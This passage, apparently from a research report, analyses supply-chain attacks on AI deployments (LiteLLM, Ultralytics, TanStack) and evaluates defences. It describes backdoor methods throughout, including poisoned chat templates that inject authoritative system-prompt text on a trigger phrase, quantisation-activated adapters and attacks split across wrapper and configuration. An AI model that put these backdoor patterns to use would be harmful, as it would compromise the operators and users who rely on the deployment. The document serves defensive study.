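An expected-source policy would have caught this attack partly because the attacker did not start from the official repository. If they had, and had brought in malicious files during the build, as in the Trivy attack, the record could have named BerriAI/litellm and the policy would have accepted it. The container image's record would also have been of limited use to users who installed LiteLLM from PyPI, unless that package had a similar record.

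### Six minutes to detection, 100 minutes to removal

Malware scanners did much better than the formal checks. TecnoAndroid reports that several security companies, which it does not name, spotted the attack within six minutes of publication. If this is right, they had found it by about 11:46 UTC, just as the container images were becoming available.

Removal took much longer. Jensen and Wang write that LiteLLM learned of the malicious release shortly before 13:00 UTC. *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (The Vanguard USA, 2026), citing the cloud-security company Wiz, reports that PyPI quarantined the package at 13:20, about 100 minutes after the upload. LiteLLM gives the time as 13:23. The last container images stayed up until 14:20 because LiteLLM had to wake the people with access to that registry.

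Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports that Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. If these were spread evenly over the 100 minutes, about 46,000 came after the first scanners had found the malware. A download does not necessarily mean a victim, since mirrors and test systems also fetch packages. Even so, the delay after detection probably did more harm than the time the scanners took to find the malware. It is unclear when the security companies told LiteLLM or PyPI what they had found.

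Public warnings came too late for most users. Socket's *LiteLLM PyPI Package and Docker Images Compromised* (2026) appeared at 13:41 UTC, after PyPI had blocked the package. A company could have benefited from the early detection only if its installer queried a scanner directly, or if the company delayed adopting new versions, even by a few hours.

Container users could also have installed the malware without deciding to upgrade. Labels such as "latest" are meant to move to each new release, and for about two and a half hours "latest" and two similar labels pointed to the malicious LiteLLM image. A server that restarted during that time and fetched "latest" would have installed it. LiteLLM's fixed version labels protected anyone who had chosen an older version.

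The scanners' speed is weak evidence of how well they would find a conjunctive attack. The LiteLLM package contained a complete credential-stealing program in files that Python ran on startup, which are an obvious place for a scanner to look.

### The first explanation of the stolen tokens

In its early updates, LiteLLM gave a different account of how the attacker got in. The company blamed an internal copy of its software that was reachable from the internet, where the team had found an unexpected user account with an inconspicuous name. LiteLLM had noticed that Claude Code sometimes included a user's GitHub token in its responses. If the internal copy had logged those responses, an intruder could have read the tokens in the logs. The company suspected that the intruder had used a recently patched vulnerability, but had not confirmed it.

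Help Net Security and IT-Administrator reported this account, with LiteLLM's caveats. Two days after the attack, the final report replaced it with an explanation involving the unrevoked key and the Agent Platform. LiteLLM left the earlier text online as a record of the investigation and added a note that parts of it were wrong.

Other companies that relied on the first version to learn from the attack might have concentrated on updating LiteLLM and deleting logs, which are sensible precautions but would not have stopped this attacker. The final version instead supports revoking exposed keys and restricting the tokens given to agents.

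Jensen and Wang say they can "confidently assert" the sequence of events. Their account is more credible because it is detailed and unflattering to their employer, but it is still a company's report on itself. According to Help Net Security, the attacker used a third engineer's account to delete the release workflow's records, which limited the logs available to investigators. Parts of the story, such as the attacker's reasons for using several identities, can only be inferred.

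### Changes after October

LiteLLM first responded as if the attacker had copied every secret. It locked the public registries, removed everyone from its GitHub organisation except one account it could trust, and began revoking every token for its internal systems and suppliers.

On 23 October, LiteLLM also replaced the key it used to sign its container images. Users then needed some assurance that the new key came from LiteLLM and not from the attacker. By 30 October, GitHub showed the commit that changed the key as verified, and LiteLLM had published the new key's fingerprint, a short code that users could check against the key they had downloaded.

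In mid-November, starting with version 1.111.0-dev.3, LiteLLM replaced its stored signing key, which an intruder could copy and use elsewhere, with Sigstore's short-lived certificates. This change alone would not have stopped the October attack, because the attacker ran the official workflow and would have received a genuine certificate in its name. Users would still have had to check which source code the workflow had built.

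On 2 November, LiteLLM (2026) announced a new release schedule and a trial of a long-term version. This may help indirectly, since the approval rule was relaxed because of pressure to publish frequent fixes. On 23 November, the project announced that Trail of Bits had helped to harden LiteLLM, with fixes still to come.

### Ultralytics: valid provenance and a poisoned cache

The December 2024 attack on the image-recognition library Ultralytics is a harder case for provenance because the records were correct about the source. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation analysed the attack for PyPI that month in *Supply-chain attack analysis*.

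One of the project's automatic workflows ran when outsiders proposed changes, and it treated part of the proposal as a command. This let the attacker, without needing a maintainer's password, put malicious files in the build cache, a store of downloaded or partly built files that speeds up later builds. The release workflow took files from the same cache, so when the maintainers published version 8.3.41, the package installed a cryptocurrency miner even though the source code was clean.

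The maintainers published 8.3.42 as a replacement, but it was also malicious because the release workflow was still vulnerable. Both had valid attestations that named the official repository and workflow. An expected-source policy would have accepted both versions, even if it checked the exact commit.

The attacker later published versions 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 using an old PyPI credential that the project had not revoked. These versions had no attestations, so a user who required attestations from the official workflow would have blocked them but installed the first pair of malicious releases. The comparison is useful because only the route to PyPI differed between the two pairs.

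A user exposed the attack by comparing the package with its source and reporting that version 8.3.41 on PyPI contained code missing from GitHub. Rebuilding the release on a clean machine, without the shared cache, would have revealed the same difference. SLSA's Build level 3 forbids one build from planting false entries in a cache that another build uses. A build that met this requirement would have been safe from this attack, but a policy based only on the repository's name would not have checked whether the build met it.

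Attackers used a similar method on a larger scale in May 2026, in a campaign known as Mini Shai-Hulud. According to LiteLLM, the campaign published malicious versions of more than 170 packages on npm, the main index of JavaScript libraries, and two on PyPI. TanStack, a widely used family of JavaScript libraries, was among the affected projects. Its developers reported that the attackers had poisoned a build cache through a proposed change, then taken the release workflow's short-lived publishing credential from the build machine's memory. The resulting packages carried valid provenance naming TanStack's real repository and workflow, so a policy that checked only those names would have accepted them.

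## How much of the pipeline is signed, traced and verified in practice

Most packages, unlike TanStack's, have no provenance for users to check. In *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026) looked up the latest version of each package on four large software registries and found that only 2.0% to 6.6% had an attestation, depending on the registry. Comparable figures for machine-learning models are harder to find. Figures on how often users check signatures are scarcer still, because users do this on their own computers and it usually leaves no public record.

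### Signed models

There appears to be no public figure for the share of Hugging Face models that are currently signed. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries*, a 2024 study, covered Hugging Face but examined signatures on individual commits, because the OpenSSF format for signing whole models was not released until 2025. At the time of the study, Hugging Face had no stated policy on signing.

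Two model sites smaller than Hugging Face have gone further in signing models. NVIDIA says it signs every version of the models it hosts in its NGC catalogue. According to OpenSSF, Google's Kaggle has tried out a system that signs models automatically when authors upload them. Neither example is good evidence about signing on Hugging Face, which had 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026 according to *modelDNA* (2026).

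It is also unclear how many files a typical signature covers. Arif and colleagues write that publishers often sign only the weights, container images or packaged programs, and rarely sign a whole bundle on open model sites. This is plausible, but they give no count.

*Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) proposes checking signatures automatically whenever a server loads a model under Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers. In July 2026 this was still a proposal. Its "warn" mode, meant for companies that are switching to signature checks, lets a model start even if the check fails. According to the paper, this mode does not guarantee integrity.

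### Tracing a quantised model to its source

People who run models on their own computers typically use a quantised copy, which a signature on the developer's original files does not cover. According to Hugging Face (2026), the volunteers who make many of these copies now determine a meaningful part of what typical users can run. Fogel and colleagues found that about 89.5% of the quantised models on Hugging Face are GGUF files.

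Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories in August 2026, of which 198 contained model files they could assess. They asked whether an outsider could repeat the conversion and get exactly the same file. This requires the full-precision weights, any calibration data that guided the rounding, the version of the conversion program, and details of how someone compiled that program. None of the 198 repositories recorded everything:

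- For 148 (75%), the weights and calibration data were available somewhere. This is an upper bound, because for some fine-tuned models the available weights were those of the parent. Only 111 (56%) met a stricter rule that the repository itself must include a full-precision GGUF file.
- The descriptions of 19 (10%) named the version of llama.cpp, the usual conversion program. Two publishers accounted for 18 of these.
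- None gave a full account of how the program was compiled, although one listed some of the settings.

The result is zero partly because GGUF has no field for these details. Many of the files may still be reproducible. Liu and Tsai repeated the conversion for two files from each of four repositories, all from one publisher. Using only what the descriptions disclosed, they reproduced one of the eight files. When they added the right compiler setting and the precision of each part of the model, which they read from the published file, they reproduced seven of the eight on a server with an Intel-type processor and five on an Apple computer.

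These repositories disclosed more than most, so the success rate would probably be lower for other repositories. Among all 198, Liu and Tsai can show only that at least three of the files they scored can be reproduced by someone who guesses the missing settings. By comparison, the Linux distribution Debian reproduces over 96% of its packages in its own tests.

A match would also leave two of the attacks described earlier undetected. The conversion copies the chat template from the publisher's full-precision file, so a poisoned template in that file would carry over. For one model, Liu and Tsai repeated the preceding step from the developer's original files and got an identical result. Doing this routinely could expose an altered template, but not weights that the developer had prepared to misbehave after quantisation, because an honest conversion reproduces those too.

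### Reading 3,130 chat templates

Opening every GGUF file on Hugging Face by hand would take one person about 300 years of full-time work, assuming 20 minutes for each of the 1.8 million files there in April 2026. Opening just one file from each of the roughly 180,000 repositories would still take 30 years.

Fogel and colleagues counted only 3,130 distinct templates, so each appears in about 575 files on average. One person could read them all in about six months. Hugging Face could store hashes of the approved templates and flag any file whose template is not among them. If the count treats any change in the text as a new template, this would flag a poisoned copy of a popular template even if the malicious lines were well hidden.

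Someone would still have to review each new template, and a tired reviewer could approve a bad one. The method also checks each template on its own, so it would miss harm that appears only when the template is used with a particular model or wrapper.

### Parent models and training data

Most models on Hugging Face have no base model listed in their records. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, collected the records of all 1,922,385 models on the site on 8 August 2025. Of these records, 29.6% listed a base model and 7.1% listed a training dataset. Some models have no base model, so a missing entry is not always an omission. An earlier count cited in *modelDNA* found that more than 60% of models had no documented parentage.

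Publishers fill in these fields themselves, and Hugging Face does not verify them. Jewitt and colleagues found 12,514 different dataset names in the models they studied but could match only 10,193 to a dataset on the site. An older study of 159,000 models, cited in *When Models Meet Users* (2026), found that 14% disclosed their training data. That is twice the share in Jewitt and colleagues' count, possibly because the older study used a different sample or defined disclosure more broadly.

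A model's written description sometimes identifies its parent when the formal metadata is missing. In *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026), a simple program searched for model names in the descriptions of derived models, after the benchmark's makers had removed the formal metadata. It found the correct parent in 54.3% of 2,055 cases. The rate across the whole site is probably lower, because the benchmark could only include models whose parent was already known.

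Even a correct parent name does not prove that the weights came from that model. Comparing the weights gives stronger evidence. *modelDNA* counts at least ten papers from 2024 to 2026 on traces of a parent model that survive changes such as fine-tuning and quantisation. These methods can show that two models are related, but they can't rule out a backdoor, because a backdoored copy of a trusted model is also related to it.

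### Attestations on software packages

Published figures for software packages vary widely because they count different things.

| What was counted | Share | Date | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packages whose latest version has an attestation | 2.0–6.6%, by registry | About May 2026 | All packages on PyPI, npm, crates.io and RubyGems |
| Popular npm packages with provenance | 51.4% | September 2026 | About 110 packages that release regularly |
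| Randomly chosen npm packages with provenance | 25.9% | September 2026 | About 115 packages that release regularly |
| Files uploaded to PyPI through Trusted Publishing | Over 20% | 2025 | PyPI's own records for one year |
| Most popular PyPI packages with attestations | 20 of 360 | November 2024 | Taken when PyPI announced the feature |

The top row is from Solarin and colleagues. The npm figures are from *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), which included only packages with at least four releases in about two and a half years. This excludes abandoned packages, which are common on npm and rarely adopt new features. The PyPI figures are from PyPI (2025) and a forum announcement, *PyPI now supports digital attestations*.

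A company that installs mainly popular, active packages should therefore find provenance for far more than 6.6% of them, though probably not for all. The share of releases with provenance is less useful, because a few projects publish so often. In each of three samples that Santos-Grueiro collected, three packages accounted for 60% to 71% of the npm releases.

Of 188 packages that had published a stable release with provenance or an attestation, 19 (10%) later published one with neither. A policy requiring an attestation on every release would have blocked those later releases, even if nothing was wrong with them.

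*Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* reports that Docker Hub, a major site for sharing container images, provided signing tools in 2024 but did not require publishers to use them.

### Rebuilding packages from source

Solarin and colleagues used a stricter check. They tested whether an outsider could rebuild a package from its public source and get the same contents. They attempted this for 34,005 packages, using only information from the registries, and ignored differences in files that don't affect the program, such as documentation. The table gives the share of all attempted packages that they rebuilt and matched, calculated from their results.

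| Registry | Packages without provenance | Packages with provenance |
|---|---|---|
| crates.io (Rust) | 65% | 84% |
| RubyGems (Ruby) | 56% | 72% |
| PyPI (Python) | 32% | 75% |
| npm (JavaScript) | 27% | 53% |

These rates make practice look somewhat better than it is, because the researchers left out packages without a valid link to a public repository. Those made up 15% to 42% of packages, depending on the registry.

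Provenance itself explains little of the difference between the columns. When Solarin and colleagues rebuilt the packages in the right-hand column without their provenance, the rate fell by at most 3.6 percentage points, and for RubyGems it rose slightly. Projects that adopt provenance seem to have tidier builds in general, so requiring every project to publish it would probably not raise the other projects to the same rate.

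A mismatch is also weak evidence of an attack. In 134 packages Solarin and colleagues examined closely, the most common causes of mismatches were different versions of build tools, changes the release workflow made to the source, and files it generated. Trivy's attackers also added source files during the build, so an automatic comparison would have put their release among many non-malicious mismatches, and someone would have had to read the differences to find the attack.

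### How many users check

Since November 2025, pnpm, a program that installs npm packages, has offered a setting that rejects a release if it has weaker evidence of origin than an earlier one. The setting is off by default. Santos-Grueiro measured its use directly by searching GitHub in September 2026, and found 4,516 public repositories that had turned it on. This count is a minimum because private repositories are not searchable, but it is small for one of the main software ecosystems.

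The setting blocked the latest version of 16 of the 1,000 most popular npm packages, in 14 cases because a maintainer had published a security fix by hand. Of the 4,516 repositories, 37% had already exempted at least one release or package from it. Most named an exact version, which is fairly safe, but 290 exempted whole packages and so would also accept a future malicious release.

The setting is weaker than an expected-source policy because it checks whether provenance exists, not which repository it names. Santos-Grueiro reconstructed 41 malicious releases from 12 attacks that used stolen credentials. The setting would have flagged 17, but the attackers could have avoided the flag on 15 of those by adding evidence of their own, usually provenance from a repository they controlled.

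Policies that check the signer's identity too exactly can raise too many alarms. A signing certificate usually includes the branch or version tag as well as the repository and workflow, and the tag changes with every release. When Santos-Grueiro simulated a rule that compared the whole identity with that of earlier releases, it raised an alarm for 76% of packages. Ignoring the branch and tag reduced this to 14%. A sensible policy therefore specifies the repository and workflow and accepts any version tag. The policy also has to reject releases with no signature, because none of the 41 malicious releases had a signature of this kind and a rule that only compared signatures would have missed them all.

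A Python lock file, which records the exact versions a project has approved, can now include details of their attestations, as snarky.ca's *Why pylock.toml includes digital attestations* explains. If a later release lacked an attestation, the change would be visible. This helps only people who use lock files, and many LiteLLM users installed the newest version instead.

### Bills of materials for AI systems

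An AI bill of materials can only be as complete as the records it is based on. Bills generated from Hugging Face's metadata in August 2025 would have left the base model blank for 70% of models and the training data blank for 93%. They also could not have listed the full conversion environment for any of the popular GGUF files that Liu and Tsai examined.

The formats also have gaps. Liu and Tsai examined CycloneDX ML-BOM, a format for listing the parts of a machine-learning system, and a draft proposal that an individual submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force and that has not been adopted as a standard. The draft records hashes of the original weights, the quantised file and the conversion program. Neither format requires a record of which calibration data was used in the conversion, and an outsider cannot work out from a program's hash how to build an equivalent one.

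Tan and colleagues propose a longer list that also includes training settings, the permissions a model needs, and whether the model comes with custom code or converters. Chat templates and system prompts are not on the list by name, so a supplier could fill in every entry and leave out the file that Fogel and colleagues poisoned.

Licence notices roughly indicate how well records are kept when people reuse a component. Common open-source licences require anyone who redistributes a work to keep the copyright notice. Jewitt and colleagues studied applications built on datasets or models that had complete notices, and found that only 6.4% of the applications had kept any of them. Developers evidently can't be relied on to pass such records along by hand, though a bill of materials might be kept more often if software copied it automatically.

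### Coverage of the components that attackers used

| Component | Attack | Measured coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Chat template | Fogel and colleagues' experiments | 3,130 distinct templates to review; repeating the quantisation step does not check them |
| Quantised weights | Attacks that quantisation activates | At least 3 of 198 popular files are reproducible, but a match would not reveal this attack |
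| Adapter | Attacks on a trusted base model | 29.6% of all models name a base model, without verification |
| Wrapper and configuration | Arif and colleagues' metadata gate | Often unsigned, according to Arif and colleagues, who give no count |
| Package uploaded with stolen credentials | LiteLLM, March 2026 | 2.0–6.6% of packages have attestations; LiteLLM had none |
| Package from the official pipeline | LiteLLM, October 2026; TanStack | Attestations can be valid; pnpm's setting would not flag them |

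Coverage is best for popular software packages, which are also where the known attacks took place, but many of the packages attacked had no attestations. Santos-Grueiro examined 1,654 npm packages that attackers compromised between April 2023 and September 2026, and found that only 17.5% had published provenance or used a trusted publisher before the attack. The plausible range is wide, from 6.5% to 43.9%, because a few large campaigns account for many of the packages. For packages that had done neither, a malicious release without provenance would have looked normal. In the same period, attackers published 119 malicious versions of 46 packages through the projects' own trusted publishers, and pnpm's setting would have flagged none of them.

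## Tests of defences that examine the whole deployment

Many split attacks would remain possible even if signatures and provenance were used more widely, because most of these checks cover one component at a time. Researchers have proposed checks that cover the exact combination of files a company runs, or what that combination does. Few of these proposals have been properly tested, and some are supported only by an argument about how the defence ought to work.

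### Signing the full bundle

The help-desk company could list the hashes of its weights, chat template, wrapper, configuration and libraries, and sign the list. Its servers would check the signature and recompute every hash before starting the service. If someone later changed the wrapper or the configuration file, its hash would no longer match and the service would not start. Editing the list to match would invalidate the signature. The company has to sign the list itself, since none of its suppliers has all the files.

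The reasoning is strong because nobody knows a feasible way to alter a file without changing its SHA-256 hash, which most of these tools use. Arif and colleagues use this reasoning to argue that full-bundle signing would block their wrapper-and-metadata gate. They tested the gate only with signatures that covered neither file, so they have no measurements of full-bundle signing.

A trial would still be worthwhile, because a company could get the details wrong in several ways:

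- The server has to reject files that are not on the list. Otherwise an attacker could leave every listed file alone and add one that the wrapper loads.
- The server has to check the files when it loads them, since a check at download misses later changes.
- An old bundle keeps its valid signature, so the server must also know which version is current.
- Some settings are not in files. The secret key that opens the wrapper-and-metadata gate could reach the server as an environment variable, which a list of file hashes does not cover.

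Computing the hashes usually takes minutes at most, even for large weights. The greater burden is signing every configuration change, even a one-word fix made outside working hours. Many companies would probably automate this with a system which would then sign whatever is in the official repositories.

An insider who gets both halves of the campaign banner into those repositories therefore gets a valid signature on the pair. A malicious publisher can sign a bad bundle directly, and LiteLLM's own pipeline signed the malware of October 2026. The signed list would still help once someone noticed the problem, because it would show investigators which files had run together.

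### Checking the wrapper while the service runs

TIF-BAH, the defence that Arif and colleagues designed, checks the wrapper during use. It has two parts, a filter (TIF) and a log (BAH), and works in three steps:

1. The filter removes comments and extra spaces from the wrapper and computes a hash of the rest, called the canonical digest.
2. It compares this digest with the digest of an approved wrapper. If they differ, the service switches to a neutral display and does not run the altered code.
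3. For each answer, the log records the wrapper's digest and whether the gate opened.

Arif and colleagues report that TIF-BAH stopped their gate in a controlled deployment. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point, and response time rose by less than 0.5%. The timing figure comes from their measurements of the attack, which computes the same hash. The drop in accuracy is odd, because a check that passes should not change the answer. For TIF-BAH, they do not report how many trials they ran or how many harmless wrappers it blocked.

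The filter needs a trusted digest to compare against, which could come from a signed release or a company's list of approved files. If the approved wrapper is already malicious, TIF-BAH will keep it in place. Arif and colleagues acknowledge this and present TIF-BAH as an addition to signing.

Another gap, which matters more for split attacks, is that the filter hashes the wrapper but not the configuration. In the campaign-banner example, once the company has approved the wrapper with its display styles, someone can switch the style without changing the hash. The company could prevent this by including the configuration file in the hash.

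The log would also be less informative in a real attack. In the experiment, the researchers knew about the gate and could record whether it opened, but an attacker's wrapper would not report this. The digest would still let a company find the answers that a bad wrapper had affected.

The designers also had to choose how much editing to tolerate. A hash of the exact bytes blocks a wrapper that someone has only reformatted, while a looser digest may accept an edit that changes what the code does. Arif and colleagues call their version a conservative middle ground, but their published procedure also strips the spaces at the start of each line. In Python, those spaces determine which lines belong to a condition, so two wrappers that behave differently could have the same digest. Ignoring comments is also risky if the wrapper contains prompt text, because the model still receives text that a programmer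 would treat as a comment.

On a production server, hashing the exact bytes seems the better choice. Nobody should be reformatting the wrapper there, and a false block only means that someone has to approve the new version.

### Comparing a chat template with the original

Fogel and colleagues released a small program that extracts the chat templates from two GGUF files and compares their hashes. If the hashes differ, it shows the changed lines and a similarity score, and returns an error code so that an automated build can stop before anyone uses the model.

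The researchers expect the comparison to reveal even partly disguised backdoors, because added lines are visible whatever they contain. This is reasonable, but someone still has to judge those lines, and they did not measure how well people do this. If the developer has not published a GGUF file to compare with, the company may have to get the template from the developer's repository.

The main difficulty is that many differences are legitimate, since organisations add their own system prompts, adjust the markers that separate speakers, or insert safety instructions. Fogel and colleagues conclude that a simple comparison would raise too many false alarms to be practical at scale. That is persuasive for a site the size of Hugging Face but less so for a company that runs five models. A reviewer there could read each set of differences once, store the hash of the approved template, and look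 again only when the hash changed.

For larger collections, the researchers suggest searching for a suspicious combination of three features:

- The template loops over the messages in the conversation.
- A condition checks the user's text for a particular phrase.
- If the condition is met, the template adds text to the system part of the prompt, which the model treats as authoritative.

Each feature is common in innocent templates, but the combination is more suspicious if the added text contains a claim of special authority, a network address or an instruction for the model to hide something.

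Fogel and colleagues write that a scanner with these rules would have flagged both poisoned files in their evaluation. This is weak evidence, because they wrote the rules knowing what the files contained. They also accept that an attacker who expected such a scanner could disguise the pattern.

A pattern scanner might well raise a false alarm on their own safety templates, because these also search the user's messages for particular strings and add instructions. The templates remove speaker markers from the user's text and label the text as untrusted. Together with a safety-oriented system prompt, the templates raised the refusal rate for malicious requests by about 12 percentage points on average across seven models.

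Neither method looks at how the template interacts with the wrapper or configuration. If an attack used an official template unchanged, the comparison would find no difference.

### Rebuilding components independently

Repeating a build from the same source exposes material that was added during or after the original build, as happened at Trivy and Ultralytics. Like Wheeler's double-compiling test, it does not expose a conjunction in the source, because both builds contain it.

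Packages that don't match their source are too common for a company to block them all. Even in the best group, Solarin and colleagues could not match 16% of packages. It would be more practical to raise an alarm when a package that used to match stops matching. This might have worked for LiteLLM, whose earlier releases matched their source.

Quantised models present a different obstacle because publishers rarely record the conversion settings, although repeating the conversion takes fairly little compute. A company can avoid this by downloading the developer's original weights and converting them itself on two machines. It then has to trust only the developer's weights, not a volunteer's converted file.

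Few companies could afford to repeat training a large model, and even an honest repeat may not match exactly. Better records would only partly help. Tan and colleagues propose a signed record of the data, code, software and training settings, but it would store the random seeds and hardware details only as hashes. A verifier could use a hash to confirm a seed the developer disclosed, but could not reliably recover an undisclosed seed to repeat the run.

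### Checking provenance along the whole chain

A chain-wide policy covers every step from the original files to the running service. The help-desk company's policy might require these records:

- The weights came from the model developer's official repository.
- The conversion program received exactly those weights and produced the GGUF file now in use.
- The wrapper and configuration came from the main branches of the company's own repositories.
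- The company's build workflow put exactly these files into the container image.

The hashes connect the records, because the output hash of each step must match the input hash of the next. If someone swapped a file between two steps, the hashes would not match.

The promotion gate that Tan and colleagues propose would enforce much of this. In their worked example, a team downloads a model that has no named signer and is in a format that can execute code when loaded. The gate quarantines the model and records what is missing, so the team can ask for a signature or convert the file to a safer format.

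The planned tests use a compromised software package, malicious model files and models with backdoors. None of these is an attack split between components that look benign. A step of an attack counts as covered if it triggers at least one of the gate's rules. A gate that quarantined everything would score 100%, so the coverage score will mean little without the false-alarm rate, which the plan also includes measuring.

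The gate admits or rejects each artefact separately, so it could admit both halves of the campaign banner. A company could fix this by treating the assembled bundle as another artefact that needs its own evidence, including a test of the complete service.

Missing records are a more immediate problem, because a policy that strictly required them would block much of what a company uses. Even when the chain of records is complete and accurate, the software it describes can be malicious, as happened at TanStack.

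### Following data from one file to another

Some tools analyse several components together to check for harmful interactions. *A Rusty Link in the AI Supply Chain* (2025) describes ConfigScan, which gives a language model a configuration file, the code that uses it and the main libraries involved. The model checks for suspicious entries, such as unusual file paths, web addresses or repository names.

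In a test on 1,000 samples, ConfigScan identified two malicious configuration files and dismissed 998 false alarms raised by a rule-based analysis. The context seems to have greatly reduced false alarms. The test provides much weaker evidence about missed attacks, because finding two out of two malicious files is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 16%.

Taint analysis is a more systematic method. It marks data from a chosen source, follows that data through the code, and raises an alarm if it reaches a sensitive place, such as a command or a network connection. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) describes an earlier system, MalHug, that combined taint analysis with pattern-matching. MalHug examined code from model files and dataset-loading scripts and found 91 malicious models among more than 705,000.

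In the help-desk example, taint analysis could follow the style setting from the configuration file to the wrapper's list of headers, and from there to the top of every answer, a connection that neither reviewer examined. But it would find the same connection if the setting added a harmless seasonal greeting, and it could not distinguish advertisements the company had approved from those it had not. It would be more useful if it listed only the connections added since the last release, so that a reviewer had only a handful to check.

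The method fails at the language model because any word in the prompt might affect any word in the answer, so a cautious analysis would report that every input affects every output. Some defences for agents instead track which instructions came from untrusted content. Arif and colleagues, in their study of multi-agent services, cite IPIGuard, a 2025 defence that restricts how such instructions spread through an agent's tools. To stop a poisoned chat template, such a defence would have to treat the template as untrusted, but existing systems generally trust it.

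MalSkillBench is still the best test of reading files together. Scanners that used a language model caught nearly all of its split attacks but raised many false alarms. A company with a few dozen skills could check these alarms by hand.

Wang and colleagues' results with large batches of changes suggest giving such a scanner only a small group of files at a time, such as one wrapper and its configuration.

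### Comparing the deployed bundle with a reference

A company can also run the exact bundle it plans to deploy and an earlier trusted version on the same inputs, and compare what they do. The order in which it swaps components matters. If testers start with the trusted version and swap in each new component on its own, they will miss a strict conjunction, which is behaviour that appears only when all the required components are present. For example, a banner that requires both the new wrapper and the new configuration won't appear when either is paired with the old version of the other.

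Testers should therefore start with the complete new bundle. If it behaves differently from the trusted version, they can restore one component at a time to its trusted version. Restoring either the wrapper or the configuration removes the banner, so the testers learn that the banner depends on both. With 40 components, they need two runs of the test set to find the difference and up to 40 more to identify the components that cause it.

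Testers also have to compare complete outputs, because even a visible banner can leave benchmark scores unchanged. For an agent, they should also compare its commands, network connections and changed files.

Fogel and colleagues report that, with random word choice switched off, repeated runs on the same hardware gave identical outputs for every model they evaluated. This makes random variation less of an obstacle to comparing answers before and after an update. If a company has only updated a logging library, any change in the answers should be explained. After a change of model, almost every answer will differ, and someone has to decide which differences matter.

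The strongest evidence comes from Li and colleagues, who compared results before and after quantisation and rejected their malicious adapters almost every time. The test favoured the defence because the examples included the kind of input that the attacker had targeted.

The comparison fails if the trusted version already contains the attack, or if no test input sets off the trigger. For chat templates, testers could reduce the second risk by recording which lines never run during the tests and having someone read them, since a poisoned template's hidden instruction would probably be among those lines. This would take little work because templates are short compared with most programs, but no published trial appears to have measured how well it works.

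### Limiting and watching the running system

Restrictions on a running service can limit the damage no matter how the attacker has divided the code. Tan and colleagues recommend giving each component only the permissions it needs, restricting its network connections and file access, and keeping central logs. The help-desk assistant, for example, may need to reach the order database but not an unknown server.

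Haryati and Zychlinski tested such limits in a small experiment. Removing the model's shell access prevented the theft, and so did restricting network lookups. Network limits would not stop a false answer or an unwanted advertisement, because the service sends those to users through a permitted connection.

Restrictions on credentials matter during the build too. After the March attack on LiteLLM, Dholakia and Jaff announced that they would run unit tests, integration tests, security scans and publishing in four isolated environments. A malicious scanner could then no longer read the publishing credentials.

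The October attack was not a controlled trial of LiteLLM's new measures, but it illustrates how one powerful credential can undo careful limits elsewhere.

Monitoring has had a much larger test. Ali and Case's ModelShield runs a model on a made-up input of the right type, such as a random image, and records the model's requests to the operating system, for example to open a file or contact a server. It labels each request with the model operation that caused it and compares the sequence of requests with 195 patterns of malicious behaviour.

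The labels address the problem of false alarms in earlier monitoring. Ordinary machine-learning software makes thousands of such requests, and Ali and Case report that 84% of the models flagged by one earlier method were false alarms. ModelShield raised no false alarms on a standard test set. It also detected all 29 published variations designed to evade other scanners.

Ali and Case then scanned 145,000 models uploaded to three sites between March and May 2026. They found 41 malicious ones, all on Hugging Face, or about one in 2,600 of the models scanned there. One gave an attacker remote control of the user's computer, and it had gone undetected for three days and been downloaded 108 times. Half of the scans took less than 12.3 seconds and 90% less than 35.5 seconds, which seems fast enough to be practical for a hosting site.

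Four existing scanners detected between 29% and 93% of the 41 malicious models that ModelShield had found. This comparison favours ModelShield because it excludes any malicious models that ModelShield missed.

ModelShield would probably miss many split attacks. It can load a model whose parts are in several files, but it does not run that model with the company's own wrapper, tools and secret keys, so a payload that depends on any of these may never run. Ali and Case acknowledge that ModelShield misses payloads that do not run during the analysis. A poisoned chat template could go undetected even if it runs, because it changes only the text that the model receives and makes no suspicious request to the operating system.

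### Which defences have faced a split attack

| Defence | Best published trial | Result on a split attack |
|---|---|---|
| Full-bundle signing | None | None |
| TIF-BAH | One controlled deployment, 2026 | Stopped the wrapper-and-metadata gate |
| Template comparison and pattern rules | Comparison tool released in 2026, without error rates | No measured result |
| Independent rebuilding | 34,005 packages, 2026 | None |
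| Chain-wide provenance policy | None for a whole chain; Tan and colleagues have published a plan | None |
| Reading linked files together | 1,000 configuration samples, 2025; 568 split attacks in agent skills, 2026 | About 99% of the split skills detected, with many false alarms |
| Comparison with a reference | Three malicious adapters, 2026 | Adapters rejected in 99–100% of test batches |
| Network and tool limits | One model on a test network, 2026 | Theft prevented |
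| ModelShield | 145,000 models, 2026 | None on attacks split between a model and its wrapper |

The successful results come from fairly easy tests. Arif and colleagues tried TIF-BAH on an attack they had built themselves. The adapter test included the targeted inputs, and the model with shell access tried to steal a secret whatever the first message said. None of these trials shows how a defence would perform against an attacker who knew about it and had time to adapt.

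### Whether complete integrity checks would be enough

Some engineers might argue that companies should apply existing defences to every file and don't need new ones for split attacks, and the known incidents give this view considerable support. Building xz from its repository would have left out the backdoor, a policy naming the correct source would have blocked the October LiteLLM image, and isolated build caches would have protected Ultralytics. Arif and colleagues also accept that their wrapper attack fails if a company signs and verifies the entire bundle.

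The same researchers take the opposite view in their study of multi-agent services, arguing that defences must consider how requests move between agents because neither the user's phrase nor the altered template is supposed to look malicious on its own. The adapters that misbehave after quantisation are stronger evidence for this view, because every part can have a valid signature and accurate records even though the combination is harmful.

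Much of the disagreement is about who the attacker is. Complete integrity checks are very effective against an outsider who alters files after approval, but offer little protection against a malicious supplier or an insider whose two changes each passed review. Most known attacks exploited missing or incomplete integrity checks, so completing those checks is probably the better first investment for most companies. But existing checks would be unlikely to find strict conjunctions, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that they are rare.

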